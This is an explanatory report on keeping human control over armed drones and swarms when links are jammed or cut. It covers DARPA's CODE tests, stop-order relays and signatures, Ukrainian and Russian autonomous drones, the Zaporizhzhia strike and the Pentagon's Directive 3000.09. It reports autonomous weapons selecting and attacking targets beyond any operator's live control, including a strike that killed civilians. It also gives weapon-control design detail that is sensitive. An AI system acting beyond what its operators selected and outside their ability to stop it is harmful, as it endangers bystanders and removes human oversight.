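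DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, about the speed of a dial-up modem in 1997, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A link that slow can carry still pictures but not live high-definition video. Scharre estimates that an untrained person can recognise a military vehicle in a picture of 10 to 20 kilobytes. That is 80 to 160 kilobits, which takes 1.6 to 3.2 seconds to send.

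At that rate the commander could receive between 19 and 37 pictures a minute, but someone who needs 10 seconds to judge each one can handle only six. A slow link therefore doesn't prevent a human from approving every target, because the commander would run out of attention before the link ran out of capacity. A 100-byte stop command takes less than a fiftieth of a second to send, although without priority it could wait three seconds behind a large message travelling the same way.

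The aircraft did much of the remaining work among themselves, sharing data, negotiating who would do what and synchronising their actions. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015) lists services they could provide to one another. For example, an aircraft with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable aircraft towards it, or aircraft could help a neighbour that had lost its navigation. They could also view a target from several angles to identify it better.

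The commander gave orders to groups of aircraft. In an example from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the commander circles some aircraft on a screen, names them "Group 1" and tells them to search an area. The software divides the search among the group and gives the group's old tasks to the remaining aircraft. It then carries out the new plan at once or waits for approval, depending on rules set before the mission.

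DARPA's public material is ambiguous about whether a human had to approve each attack. Scharre describes a 2016 video in which a group of aircraft reports with 90% confidence that it has found an anti-aircraft missile system. It shows the commander a photo and the expected damage, with a hospital just outside the affected area, and the commander clicks "Yes". In another video, a team breaks off to attack an unexpected high-priority target, and Scharre infers that it needs no further permission. DARPA's programme web page, *CODE*, says that a supervisor would approve or disapprove the team's actions, but also that the aircraft would engage targets "as appropriate under established rules of engagement".

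Bradford Tousley, who headed the DARPA office in charge of CODE, told Scharre that humans made the final decision, but that the rules of engagement would determine whether they had to approve each target. Those rules might be looser in an intense war. Tousley also acknowledged that a swarm able to carry out a mission could carry it out against the wrong target.

### Flights with the link cut

After early flights in California, DARPA tested CODE at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. The aircraft began under a human commander. The testers then cut off their communications and satellite navigation for extended periods while the aircraft searched for targets behind simulated air defences. The aircraft attacked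 both planned and unexpected targets "without live human direction".

The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigershark drones and up to 14 simulated aircraft over four runs. DARPA (2019) said the aircraft achieved their mission objectives even without communications and GPS. Previously, a drone that lost its link would go back to its last programmed mission, but with CODE a team could respond together to new targets and threats. The US Navy's aviation command was to take over the software.

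DARPA published no success rates. Even four successful runs would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails 30% of the time has a 24% chance of completing four in a row. The Tigersharks had only about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. DARPA scaled the simulated threats to match, but computing and radio delays do not shrink in the same way. If a team takes two seconds to agree on a plan, an aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres, and one ten times as fast covers 600.

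DARPA's announcements do not mention tests of a stop order, which is the bigger gap for human control. They show that the aircraft could continue without their commander, but not whether a commander who regained contact with one aircraft could stop the rest, or how often the aircraft chose a wrong target while out of contact.

### When the fleet splits

Tousley thought that enough communication would survive to keep a human involved. He said an enemy may be able to jam a link over 1,000 miles, but would find it much harder to jam the link between two missiles flying 300 metres apart. Short links are harder to jam because a radio signal's strength in open space falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver 300 metres from a transmitter gets a signal about 29 million times stronger than one 1,000 miles away. But short links between neighbours connect the robots to one another and not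 necessarily to a human. If a mountain or a jammer separates two clusters of robots, the fleet splits into groups that cannot communicate with each other, which is called a partition.

Suppose 12 armed drones split into two groups of six that can't contact each other. Before the split, the eastern group had been assigned a target. The western group can't tell whether the eastern group has destroyed the target, is about to attack it or has been shot down. If the western group attacks too, it may hit rescuers who have arrived since the first strike, but if it holds back, the target may not be attacked at all.

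An occasional message between the groups reduces this uncertainty but cannot remove it. Computer scientists explain why with the Two Generals problem. Two generals on opposite sides of a valley will win only if they attack together, and the enemy in the valley may capture any messenger. General A sends an order to attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that the order arrived. General B sends back a confirmation, but does not know whether A received it. A can acknowledge the confirmation, but then A does not know whether the acknowledgment arrived.

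Adding more messages cannot guarantee that the generals always act alike. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and take the one with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message gets no reply, so the sender must act the same way whether or not it arrives. The receiver has to match the sender, and so must also act the same way in both cases. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter plan would work. This means the shortest plan cannot contain any messages, but without messages A cannot tell B to attack.

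Repetition still helps in practice. If each message has an independent 90% chance of arriving, three copies give a 99.9% chance that at least one does. But a jammer that blocks one copy will probably block the others too.

The problem matters less for stopping than for attacking, because a group can usually stop safely without knowing what the other group is doing. There are exceptions, such as when one group is jamming enemy radars to protect the other. The commander also cannot know that a distant group has stopped without a reply.

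An expiring permission solves this without a reply, because the commander knows that no group may fire after the last renewal expires. Each renewal must state when it expires. If a robot instead started a new 60-second countdown whenever a renewal arrived, a message that took five minutes to travel between groups would revive a permission that should have lapsed. The robots' clocks must also agree, even without satellite navigation. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than two seconds after a day, so a small safety margin is enough.

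### Dividing authority before launch

The generals could avoid their problem by agreeing on a default before they part, and a fleet's commander can likewise decide in advance what each group may do if it is cut off. CODE's mission rules already separated plans that the software could carry out at once from plans that needed approval. A commander could extend such rules in several ways to cover a split in the network.

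One option is to divide the map and let each drone attack only in its own area, so two groups never have authority over the same target. This works without any communication, but it leaves an area uncovered if its drones are lost.

Another is a majority rule, under which a group may attack only if it contains more than half of the original fleet. In a fleet of 12 drones, a group needs seven, so two separate groups can't both be allowed to attack. But if the fleet splits evenly, neither group may attack. An enemy could also stop the whole fleet from attacking by destroying six drones, because the survivors can't tell whether the missing drones were shot down or are out of contact.

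A commander can also limit how many times each drone may fire before it needs new permission. If the limit is two, 12 drones can fire at most 24 times without supervision, however the fleet splits. This limits the damage in Scharre's extreme case, where a weapon keeps hitting the wrong targets until it is empty, but it does not prevent mistakes.

The November 2018 tests seem to have followed the opposite principle. The CODE aircraft kept pursuing their mission's purpose after they lost contact, and engaged simulated targets, including some that were not in the plan. This makes a fleet hard to disable by jamming, but once contact is lost, the only human control left is the rules written before takeoff.

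### Passing on a stop order

If the commander can still reach one robot, that robot can pass a stop order to the others. CODE's aircraft were to carry mesh radios, which relay messages from one machine to the next, and drone crews in Ukraine use mesh links as well as fibre-optic cable to get around jamming. A relay can work as follows:

1. The commander gives the stop order a unique number and sends it to every robot within reach.
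2. A robot that receives the order checks it, stops its own attack and stores the order.
3. It sends the order to every robot in range and repeats it at intervals, in case some have missed it.
4. A robot that already has an order with that number does not process it again.
5. When a robot from a separated group comes back into range, it receives the stored order.

If an order has to pass through five links in a row and each transmission succeeds 90% of the time, it reaches the last robot only 59% of the time. Making up to three attempts on each link raises this to 99.5%, if the attempts fail independently. A second route through different robots helps even when a robot on the first route has been destroyed.

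A stop order must not switch off a robot's radio, because the robots behind it in the network may have no other connection. A separate circuit can disarm the weapon while the radio keeps relaying messages. Airborne drones also need to keep flying until they reach a safe place to land.

### One captured robot in the chain

In a relay network, every robot can interfere with orders meant for the others. If the fleet accepts any correctly formatted order, an enemy who captures one robot and controls its software can use it to halt all the others within seconds, because they will relay the false order. The enemy can also send false renewals to keep the fleet firing after the commander has tried to stop it.

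The commander can sign each order with a private key that no robot carries, while the robots hold only a public key that checks the signature. A captured robot can then forward or withhold an order, but it cannot write a new one or change an old one unnoticed. Encrypting the radio network with one shared key does not give this protection, since the captured robot has the key.

| What the captured robot does | Unsigned orders | Signed orders | Signed orders with a fixed expiry time |
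|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a false stop order | The fleet stops | The fleet rejects it | The fleet rejects it |
| Sends a false renewal | The fleet stays armed | The fleet rejects it | The fleet rejects it |
| Replays an old renewal | The fleet stays armed | The fleet may accept it | The fleet rejects it |
| Withholds a real stop order | Robots behind it continue | Robots behind it continue | Robots behind it continue until their permission runs out |

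Expiry times therefore protect against a robot that withholds stop orders, but that robot can also withhold renewals and so disarm any robots that have no other route to the commander. Each robot needs at least two routes that share no relay to guard against one captured robot, and three to guard against two. Small groups at the edge of a partition will often have only one route.

Comparing messages is a poor substitute for signatures. Suppose that a robot receives "stop" from the commander's station, but a neighbouring robot reports that the station told it to continue. The first robot can't tell whether the neighbour's report is false or someone has taken over the station and is sending different orders to different robots. Computer scientists have proved that without signatures, a group needs at least four participants to guarantee agreement when one of them may be sending false messages.

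DARPA's 2015 plan for CODE's software architecture included "segregated, multi-level security". Even multi-level security in the strict sense would not stop a captured aircraft with valid access from sending its neighbours false information at the level it was permitted to use.

Signatures do not solve that problem either, because they show who sent a report, not whether it is true. A captured drone could report a missile launcher where there is a bus and sign the report with its own valid key. The other drones might then propose an attack, or start one if their mission rules allow it. Requiring a second drone to see the target for itself would block this but add some delay. This check would be less useful against a good decoy, since drones that run the same recognition software may all make the same mistake.

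## Drones under jamming in Ukraine: from target lock to no link at all

Drone crews in Ukraine have to expect a broken link on every flight. Both sides jam the front line so intensely that many radio-controlled drones never reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which gives no figure for these losses. Loss estimates from the first years of the war are a poor guide to 2026, because both armies have since changed their drones to cope with jamming. Some of the new designs protect the link and others work without it, and they differ mainly in how late a human can still call off an attack.

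### From a cable to no antenna

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. These drones unwind a thin cable behind them that carries the pictures and commands otherwise sent by radio. Radio jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the operator can steer until impact or turn the drone away at the last second. But the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

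In 2025 Russia also began linking its drones through mesh networks. It relied on them more heavily after SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. The operator has the same control as over a direct radio link, as long as at least one chain of relays still reaches the attacking drone.

Ukraine has put more effort into onboard software. In last-mile autonomy, the operator marks a target in the video picture, and the software steers the drone through its final approach. If jamming cuts the link, the drone carries on towards the marked target. This is a "continue" procedure restricted to a single target, which fits the US recommendation that a weapon with communication problems should attack only what a human selected beforehand. The operator can break off the attack while the link lasts, but the link often fails during the final approach because armies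 tend to place jammers close to whatever they want to protect.

Ukraine's "Spider Web" attack deep inside Russia on 1 June 2025 probably used similar software. The software could guide the drones to their targets if they lost contact with their operators, according to an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, reported by Defense News (2025).

Some Russian drones now carry no antenna for reaching an operator at all. Their crews decide everything before launch.

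| Design | What the human decides | When the decision becomes final | Can a stop order arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | The target and the whole approach | At impact | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Relay between drones | The target and the whole approach | At impact, or when the last route fails | Yes, while one route survives |
| Last-mile autonomy | The target | When the link fails after the operator has marked the target | Only until the link fails |
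| No antenna | The place and the type of target | At launch | No |

### How much target lock helps

Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry is promoting a technology that it buys. The increase does not show that the guidance became more accurate, because flying ten times as many guided drones could have produced the same result.

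The ministry also ran tests that month in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers that distance in 20 seconds, while a vehicle travelling at 10 metres a second moves 200 metres. The drone will keep following even if the vehicle pulls up beside a bus.

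The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a target-lock module that other manufacturers can add to their drones. It told customers the module raises hit rates two to five times, costs from $150 and adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. A fivefold improvement is possible only if no more than one drone in five hit its target before, so the upper figure must come from difficult conditions or poor pilots. Even the lower figure would justify the expense. If a $1,000 drone hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $5,000. With a $150 module and a doubled hit rate, each hit costs $1,150 / 0.4, or $2,875.

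Turing Post's *Topic 39* reports a larger gain in hit probability, from 10–20% to 70–80%, in trials of AI-enabled drones. It doesn't identify who ran the trials, and the result may be too old to describe the front in 2026.

Purchases are a better sign of how far the technology has spread. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded a $50 million contract for 33,000 AI strike kits for Ukraine, or about $1,500 each, according to DroneXL (2025). Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, told a webinar covered by Defense Daily that systems needing little or no human intervention still fall short of their promise.

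### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. One drone missed the station, struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48.

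The public account comes almost entirely from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and Hindustan Times all retell it, so they do not independently confirm it. The New York Times relied on Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators, who work for one side in the war, but its reporters also saw some of the evidence themselves.

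That evidence consists of two unexploded drones of the same general type, which Rzeczpospolita says were used in earlier attacks. Each contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the US chipmaker Nvidia sells from $249 to buyers including students and developers. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its product. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Ukrainian specialists said they could read an unencrypted module, which held terrain images for navigation and code specifying the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

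The missing antennas do not prove that the software chose targets, because, as Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone could fly a programmed route without an antenna. The code is much stronger evidence, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates would not need a list of target types. However, the news accounts contain only the specialists' description of the code.

Whether the drone that killed three people worked in the same way is less certain. Meduza notes that its wreckage does not appear in the New York Times article, yet also refers to the unencrypted computer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia". The Insider places the computers in the wreckage of other drones. It is plausible that the fatal drone worked this way, because it flew in a silent group and investigators had found the same combination of camera, computer and missing antenna before. Investigators think that it was heading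 for the station's propane tanks, because the software had been trained to recognise them, but the drone sent back no video to confirm this.

Bondar called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. In Rzeczpospolita's version, this holds only if the findings are confirmed.

The accounts also differ on what the operators did. According to Hindustan Times, they sent the drone to an area without designating a target. Meduza writes that operators program such a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where it picks the final object. Both accounts can be true if the operators chose the station and the software chose what to hit there. The operators would then have decided less than in last-mile autonomy, but more than if they had sent the drone to search a whole district.

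A live link might have prevented these deaths, because an operator watching the video might have noticed the people or steered past the building that the drone apparently failed to get round. But Russian operators had deliberately sent explosives to a petrol station in a city, and local officials also described attacks on fuel pumps and propane tanks. The presence of civilians would have given such operators little reason to stop the attack.

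The unencrypted computer was also a security failure for the Russians, because anyone who recovers such a drone can find out which objects it targets and disguise them. Residents of Zaporizhzhia have been putting plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. If Russia encrypts the next version, such countermeasures will be harder to design, and investigators will lose their best evidence of what the drone was doing.

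### A Ukrainian test and a Swedish demonstration

AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that drones in "Terminator Mode" had killed Russian soldiers in a 2024 trial. The drones had no connection to a human, sent no video, and were to attack everything they found in a particular area. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the trial involved ten drones and killed two soldiers. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated it.

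This claim has weaker support than the account of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that it comes from a supplier of the technology, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Since the drones sent no video, someone must have counted the dead by other means. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the trial as unconfirmed.

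If Kokhanovskyy's description is right, the drones distinguished enemies from everyone else only by whether they were inside the area's boundary. This is less reckless at the front than in a city, since the trial reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar, where most people were soldiers. But the boundary would not protect anyone inside it who was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, or a civilian who had stayed behind.

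Ukraine has continued to test systems that choose targets on their own. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that recent tests in occupied Crimea targeted fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians. Ordinary operations also use preset areas. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes software from the company Swarmer that lets an operator set a target zone. A swarm, usually of three drones, then searches the zone for enemy positions, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when.

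A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 kept more human control. A BAE Systems Bofors drone running software from the startup Scaleout searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. Humans had set its parameters in advance. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) mentions a human-drawn map in its headline and reports that a pilot stood by with a continuous connection. The drone did not need the link, but the pilot could have used it to intervene.

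Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how the software selects a target, using a separate flight at −18 °C as its example:

1. The drone looks for three types of vehicle: missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles.
2. It estimates how far away each one is from its known size and its apparent size in the picture.
3. It gives every detected vehicle a score and flies towards the highest.
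4. If that vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to its last known position and searches for it again.
5. When it finds the vehicle, it closes in.

Misidentifying the type of vehicle also affects the estimated distance. In a simple camera model, distance equals the camera's focal length times the object's real height, divided by its height in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres high that appears 30 pixels high is 100 metres away. If the software mistakes it for a type that is 4 metres high, it will estimate the distance as 133 metres. Scaleout reports that combining many pictures reduced the error to 1 or 2 metres, though heavy fog made recognition harder.

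If a drone loses sight of a vehicle driving at 10 metres a second, the vehicle can be 300 metres away after half a minute, and the drone may find a similar one near the old position. The software can also switch to a higher-scoring target in mid-flight without human approval. The operator who approved the mission has therefore approved a rule for ranking targets, and may not know which vehicle the software will select.

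### What limits can replace

Being able to stop a drone after launch is useful because circumstances change. Last-mile autonomy and a drone without an antenna can both leave the operator unable to intervene, but for very different lengths of time. Suppose that people arrive near a target at random, on average once every 10 minutes. The chance that at least one person arrives is about 3% during the last 20 seconds of an attack and 41% over the 320 seconds of the Swedish mission. A drone flying at 100 km/h would need 8.4 minutes to cover the 14 km from the front line to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and the chance of an arrival in that time is 57%.

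A time limit reduces this risk because it ends the attack even when no stop order can get through. But unless someone can renew or revoke it, the operator has to choose the whole duration before launch. When the limit expires, the armed drone is still in the air and has to go somewhere. The Danish company Nordic Wing makes Raptor attack drones, which need a human to confirm the target. According to the company's account in Nordic Defence Sector, a Raptor destroys itself in the air if it can't find its target, runs low on power or loses its radio uplink for a prolonged period. Jamming can therefore cause the loss of a drone, but cannot turn it into an unsupervised weapon for long. Falling debris is still a danger over a city.

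An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. If its navigation drifts by 2% of the distance flown, it will be 280 metres off course after 14 km, enough to put it over the wrong street. The drone can correct the error by comparing the ground below with stored terrain images, if it has a clear view of the ground and the landscape has not changed too much. The boundary should also lie well inside the area the operator considers safe to attack, because an explosion near the edge can kill people beyond it.

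How well a limit on target type works depends on what else is in the area. For example, an area might contain two military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles. If the software recognises 90% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them, it will report on average 1.8 real trucks and 2 false ones, so more than half of its reports will be wrong. Without the civilian vehicles, it would make none of these false reports. Testing the software on its own therefore cannot show that it is safe to use.

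The type of target also has to be a sensible choice. Software that recognises every propane tank perfectly would still attack tanks that civilians use. An off-switch lets someone correct such a decision after launch, when a commander learns that the coordinates were wrong or that a ceasefire has begun. Preset limits can confine the damage to a known place and period, but they do not change when such news arrives.

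### Cutting the link on purpose

Armies have good reasons to cut the link anyway. A drone without one gives the enemy no control signal to jam and does not reveal where its operator is. This can save the crew's lives, because an enemy who locates a transmitter can shell it. Radio silence also makes the drone itself harder to detect. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, has said that AI can make Russian strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*.

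Cutting the link also stops outsiders from seizing the control channel, because the drone no longer accepts any commands. But it also prevents the owner from shutting the drone down remotely, and it does not protect against software tampering before launch or enemy decoys that fool the camera.

Supporters of such weapons compare them with artillery. A crew can't recall a shell either, and a drone with recognition software can at least assess the scene just before it strikes. Lorenz Meier, head of the drone software company Auterion, compares its target-lock system to "fire and forget" missiles, for which a human sets the target, The Decoder reports. The comparison is fair for last-mile autonomy but weaker for drones that search, because a gun crew knows roughly where its shell will land and waits a minute or two at most. The crew of a searching drone knows only the area and the type of target,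 and the search may take much longer.

Critics reply that supervision of these weapons ends at launch. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, written just before treaty talks in Geneva, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues that once jamming has cut off a drone, liability can be judged only on decisions made before launch. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". It may also be impossible to verify afterwards what the drone detected, which makes it hard to prove that a commander intended or should have foreseen a particular death.

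Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls human control in such missions an illusion. That claim seems too strong for a drone that searches a small area for a few minutes when its crew has good reason to think only enemy vehicles are there. It is much closer to the truth in a city, where the crew cannot know who will be standing beside the target.

Some people in Ukraine's arms industry share part of this concern. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. Another expert in the same article warned that a drone sent 200 km on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians. The expert preferred to have an operator guide the drone to the target area and let it search alone only if it lost contact there.

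Designers could also give the drone a receiver but no transmitter. The drone would stay silent, and the operator would transmit only to stop it, from an antenna placed well away from the crew. The receiver would need to authenticate the stop command. Jamming could still block the command, but the owner would be no worse off than with a drone that has no antenna, apart from a little extra cost and weight. A permission that expires unless the crew renews it would be safer, but the crew would have to transmit regularly, and a jammer could again end the attack by blocking the renewals.

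## The Pentagon's rule for weapons that lose communications

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has set US military policy on weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), allowed certain armed drones that lost contact with their operators to finish attacking a target that a human had already chosen, but not to pick a new one. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains this rule. Other parts of the new text serve some of the same purpose, but they leave more to the officials who approve weapons.

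The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and not, for example, the CIA. The directive also excludes mines, unarmed machines and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It therefore doesn't cover a reconnaissance helicopter like the Fire Scout unless the helicopter carries weapons. It probably doesn't cover a fibre-optic attack drone whose operator steers it all the way to impact either.

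### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, and the 2023 text specifies that an operator is a person. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may track possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact, so a weapon with only last-mile autonomy counts as semi-autonomous.

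In 2023 the department added a definition of "specific target group" that covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version and is not a neutral judge of the policy, but the definition does settle some real cases. Investigators suspect that the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had orders to attack any propane tank. A drone with those orders would be an autonomous weapon, even though humans chose the petrol station.

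A weakness of the definitions is that the same machine can fit both. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select its own targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one that is *intended* not to. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023, however, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether to attack. If the link to such a drone fails, it matters a great deal whether its software enforces the wait for approval or only the crew's instructions do.

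### The clause of 2012

The lost-communications clause covered semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into unmanned platforms. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", these weapons were not to select and attack any target that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

The word "degraded" meant that the rule applied to a slow or intermittent link as well as a dead one. A target chosen by an intruder would not count as "authorised", so the clause depended on authentication without mentioning it. The clause did not specify whether the drone should hold, return or land, or require it to break off an attack already under way.

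A design that broke the rule could still go ahead if three senior officials approved it before development and again before it entered service. The rule did not cover autonomous weapons, which needed the same approval unless they fell under an exemption.

### What changed in 2023

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Arms Control Association found the two texts remarkably similar at first, but saw significant differences on a closer reading. The table compares the clauses most relevant to a weapon that has lost contact.

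| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| What testing and training must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Outsiders | Minimise failures that could give them control | Design against their "interfering with the operation of the system" |
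| Controls | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The same, with a clearer division of tasks between operator and machine |
| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles | Also weapons stationed away from the base they defend, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New tests, and new approval if the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
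| Waiver in an emergency | Three officials request it together, and it cannot cover the legal review | Any one of four officials may request it, and the exception for the legal review is gone |

Scharre's commentary does not mention the missing lost-communications clause. The directive's drafters may have thought it redundant, because a weapon that picks its own targets is not semi-autonomous. The 2023 text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. A drone programmed to choose new targets if its link fails has such a mode, so it needs approval, much as it did before.

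However, the department gave up a specific test. Under the 2012 clause, a tester could cut the link, put an unselected vehicle in front of the drone and see whether the drone attacked it. The 2023 text requires realistic testing and lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it does not specify what the weapon must do when they occur. The old rule remains in the department's 2021 safety guide as a recommendation, which is weaker than a directive.

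The new exemptions for supervised weapons may matter more. Scharre points out that under the 2012 text, people were on site and could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A weapon that defends a base from several kilometres away, or that rides on an uncrewed boat, may have nobody near it, in which case the communications link is the only way to shut it down. These exemptions cover only weapons aimed at objects such as missiles and vehicles, but a faulty weapon can still fire at a friendly aircraft with people inside.

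A strict reading of the definitions would close this gap. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack even if the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming as a cause of failure. A weapon that operators can stop only through a single radio link that an enemy can jam would not meet that standard, but one whose permission to attack expires might. It is not known whether Pentagon reviewers read the text this way.

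### Limits of time and area

The most useful rule for a weapon out of contact is now the requirement that weapons complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what their commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

If a commander allows a weapon 30 minutes and the link fails after 10, the weapon may continue for another 20. It must then stop, because it needs new input and none can arrive. The rule resembles an expiring permission that lasts for the whole mission. Scharre correctly concludes that the department cannot field weapons without any limits on time and area, but the directive sets no maximum for either. A commander who intends a 12-hour search over 10,000 square kilometres would also comply with the rule.

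The directive requires "appropriate" protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that a mistaken attack or an outsider's interference could cause. Testers must attack the software repeatedly during development and show, before a weapon enters service, that its owners can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour. Fast updates help when a whole fleet shares a fault, but they also give an intruder another way in, so they need at least as much protection as the control link.

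The department asks for clear procedures to deactivate functions and, in its ethical principles for AI, for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not specify that these procedures must work under jamming, or that any off-switch must be separate from the software it is supposed to stop.

### Three drones without a link

Three invented cases show how far these rules reach.

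If an operator marks an enemy truck in a drone's video feed and jamming cuts the link 20 seconds before impact, both versions of the directive allow the drone to continue, because a human selected the truck. Neither version requires it to turn away if bystanders appear after the link is lost. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link.

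Suppose jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator while it is attacking a truck. The truck disappears under trees, and the drone then sees a truck of the same model on the far side. The 2012 clause would have let the drone resume its attack on the original truck but not attack a different one. Telling them apart gets harder the longer the original is out of sight. At 10 metres a second, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 0.03 square kilometres after 10 seconds. After two minutes the circle covers 4.5 square kilometres and could contain many similar trucks. A designer could therefore make the drone give up after searching for 10 seconds.

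Under the 2023 text, the drone's classification depends on what its designers intended. If they programmed it to target the nearest similar truck, it has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval. If they meant it to follow the original truck and it picks the wrong one, it is still semi-autonomous, and the wrong choice counts as an error. But designers may know from tests that the drone picks the wrong truck one time in five. Calling that unintended seems too generous, and reviewers should ask for the error rate before they accept that the drone is semi-autonomous.

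Just Security describes a harder version, in which a swarm of drones sets out to attack a tank formation that was spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. A tank driving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away by then, and the drones cannot tell which tanks belonged to the group the commander selected. The commander could clarify this over a working link, but if the link is down, the cautious reading is that the selection no longer applies.

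Senior officials might approve an autonomous drone that searches an area of 10 by 10 km for missile launchers for up to an hour. If the link fails after five minutes, either version of the directive allows the drone to go on selecting and attacking launchers for the remaining 55 minutes, because the 2012 clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons. The officials could make a working link a condition of their approval, but the directive does not require it. Weapons of roughly this kind have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters without an operator.

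Of these three drones, the 2012 clause would have restricted only the one that lost its truck. A human had already selected the first drone's target, and the third had permission to select its own.

### An order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In late September, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* still cited the 2023 version, and no new text had become public by early December. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a text without publishing it.

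The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor how a system operates and correct it when necessary. Taken literally, that requirement would be hard to reconcile with using a drone that nobody can contact. The White House also wants to prevent companies and adversaries from disabling AI systems that troops depend on. It is unclear whether this would cover a satellite service such as Starlink, which is not itself the AI system but can cut supervisors off from it.

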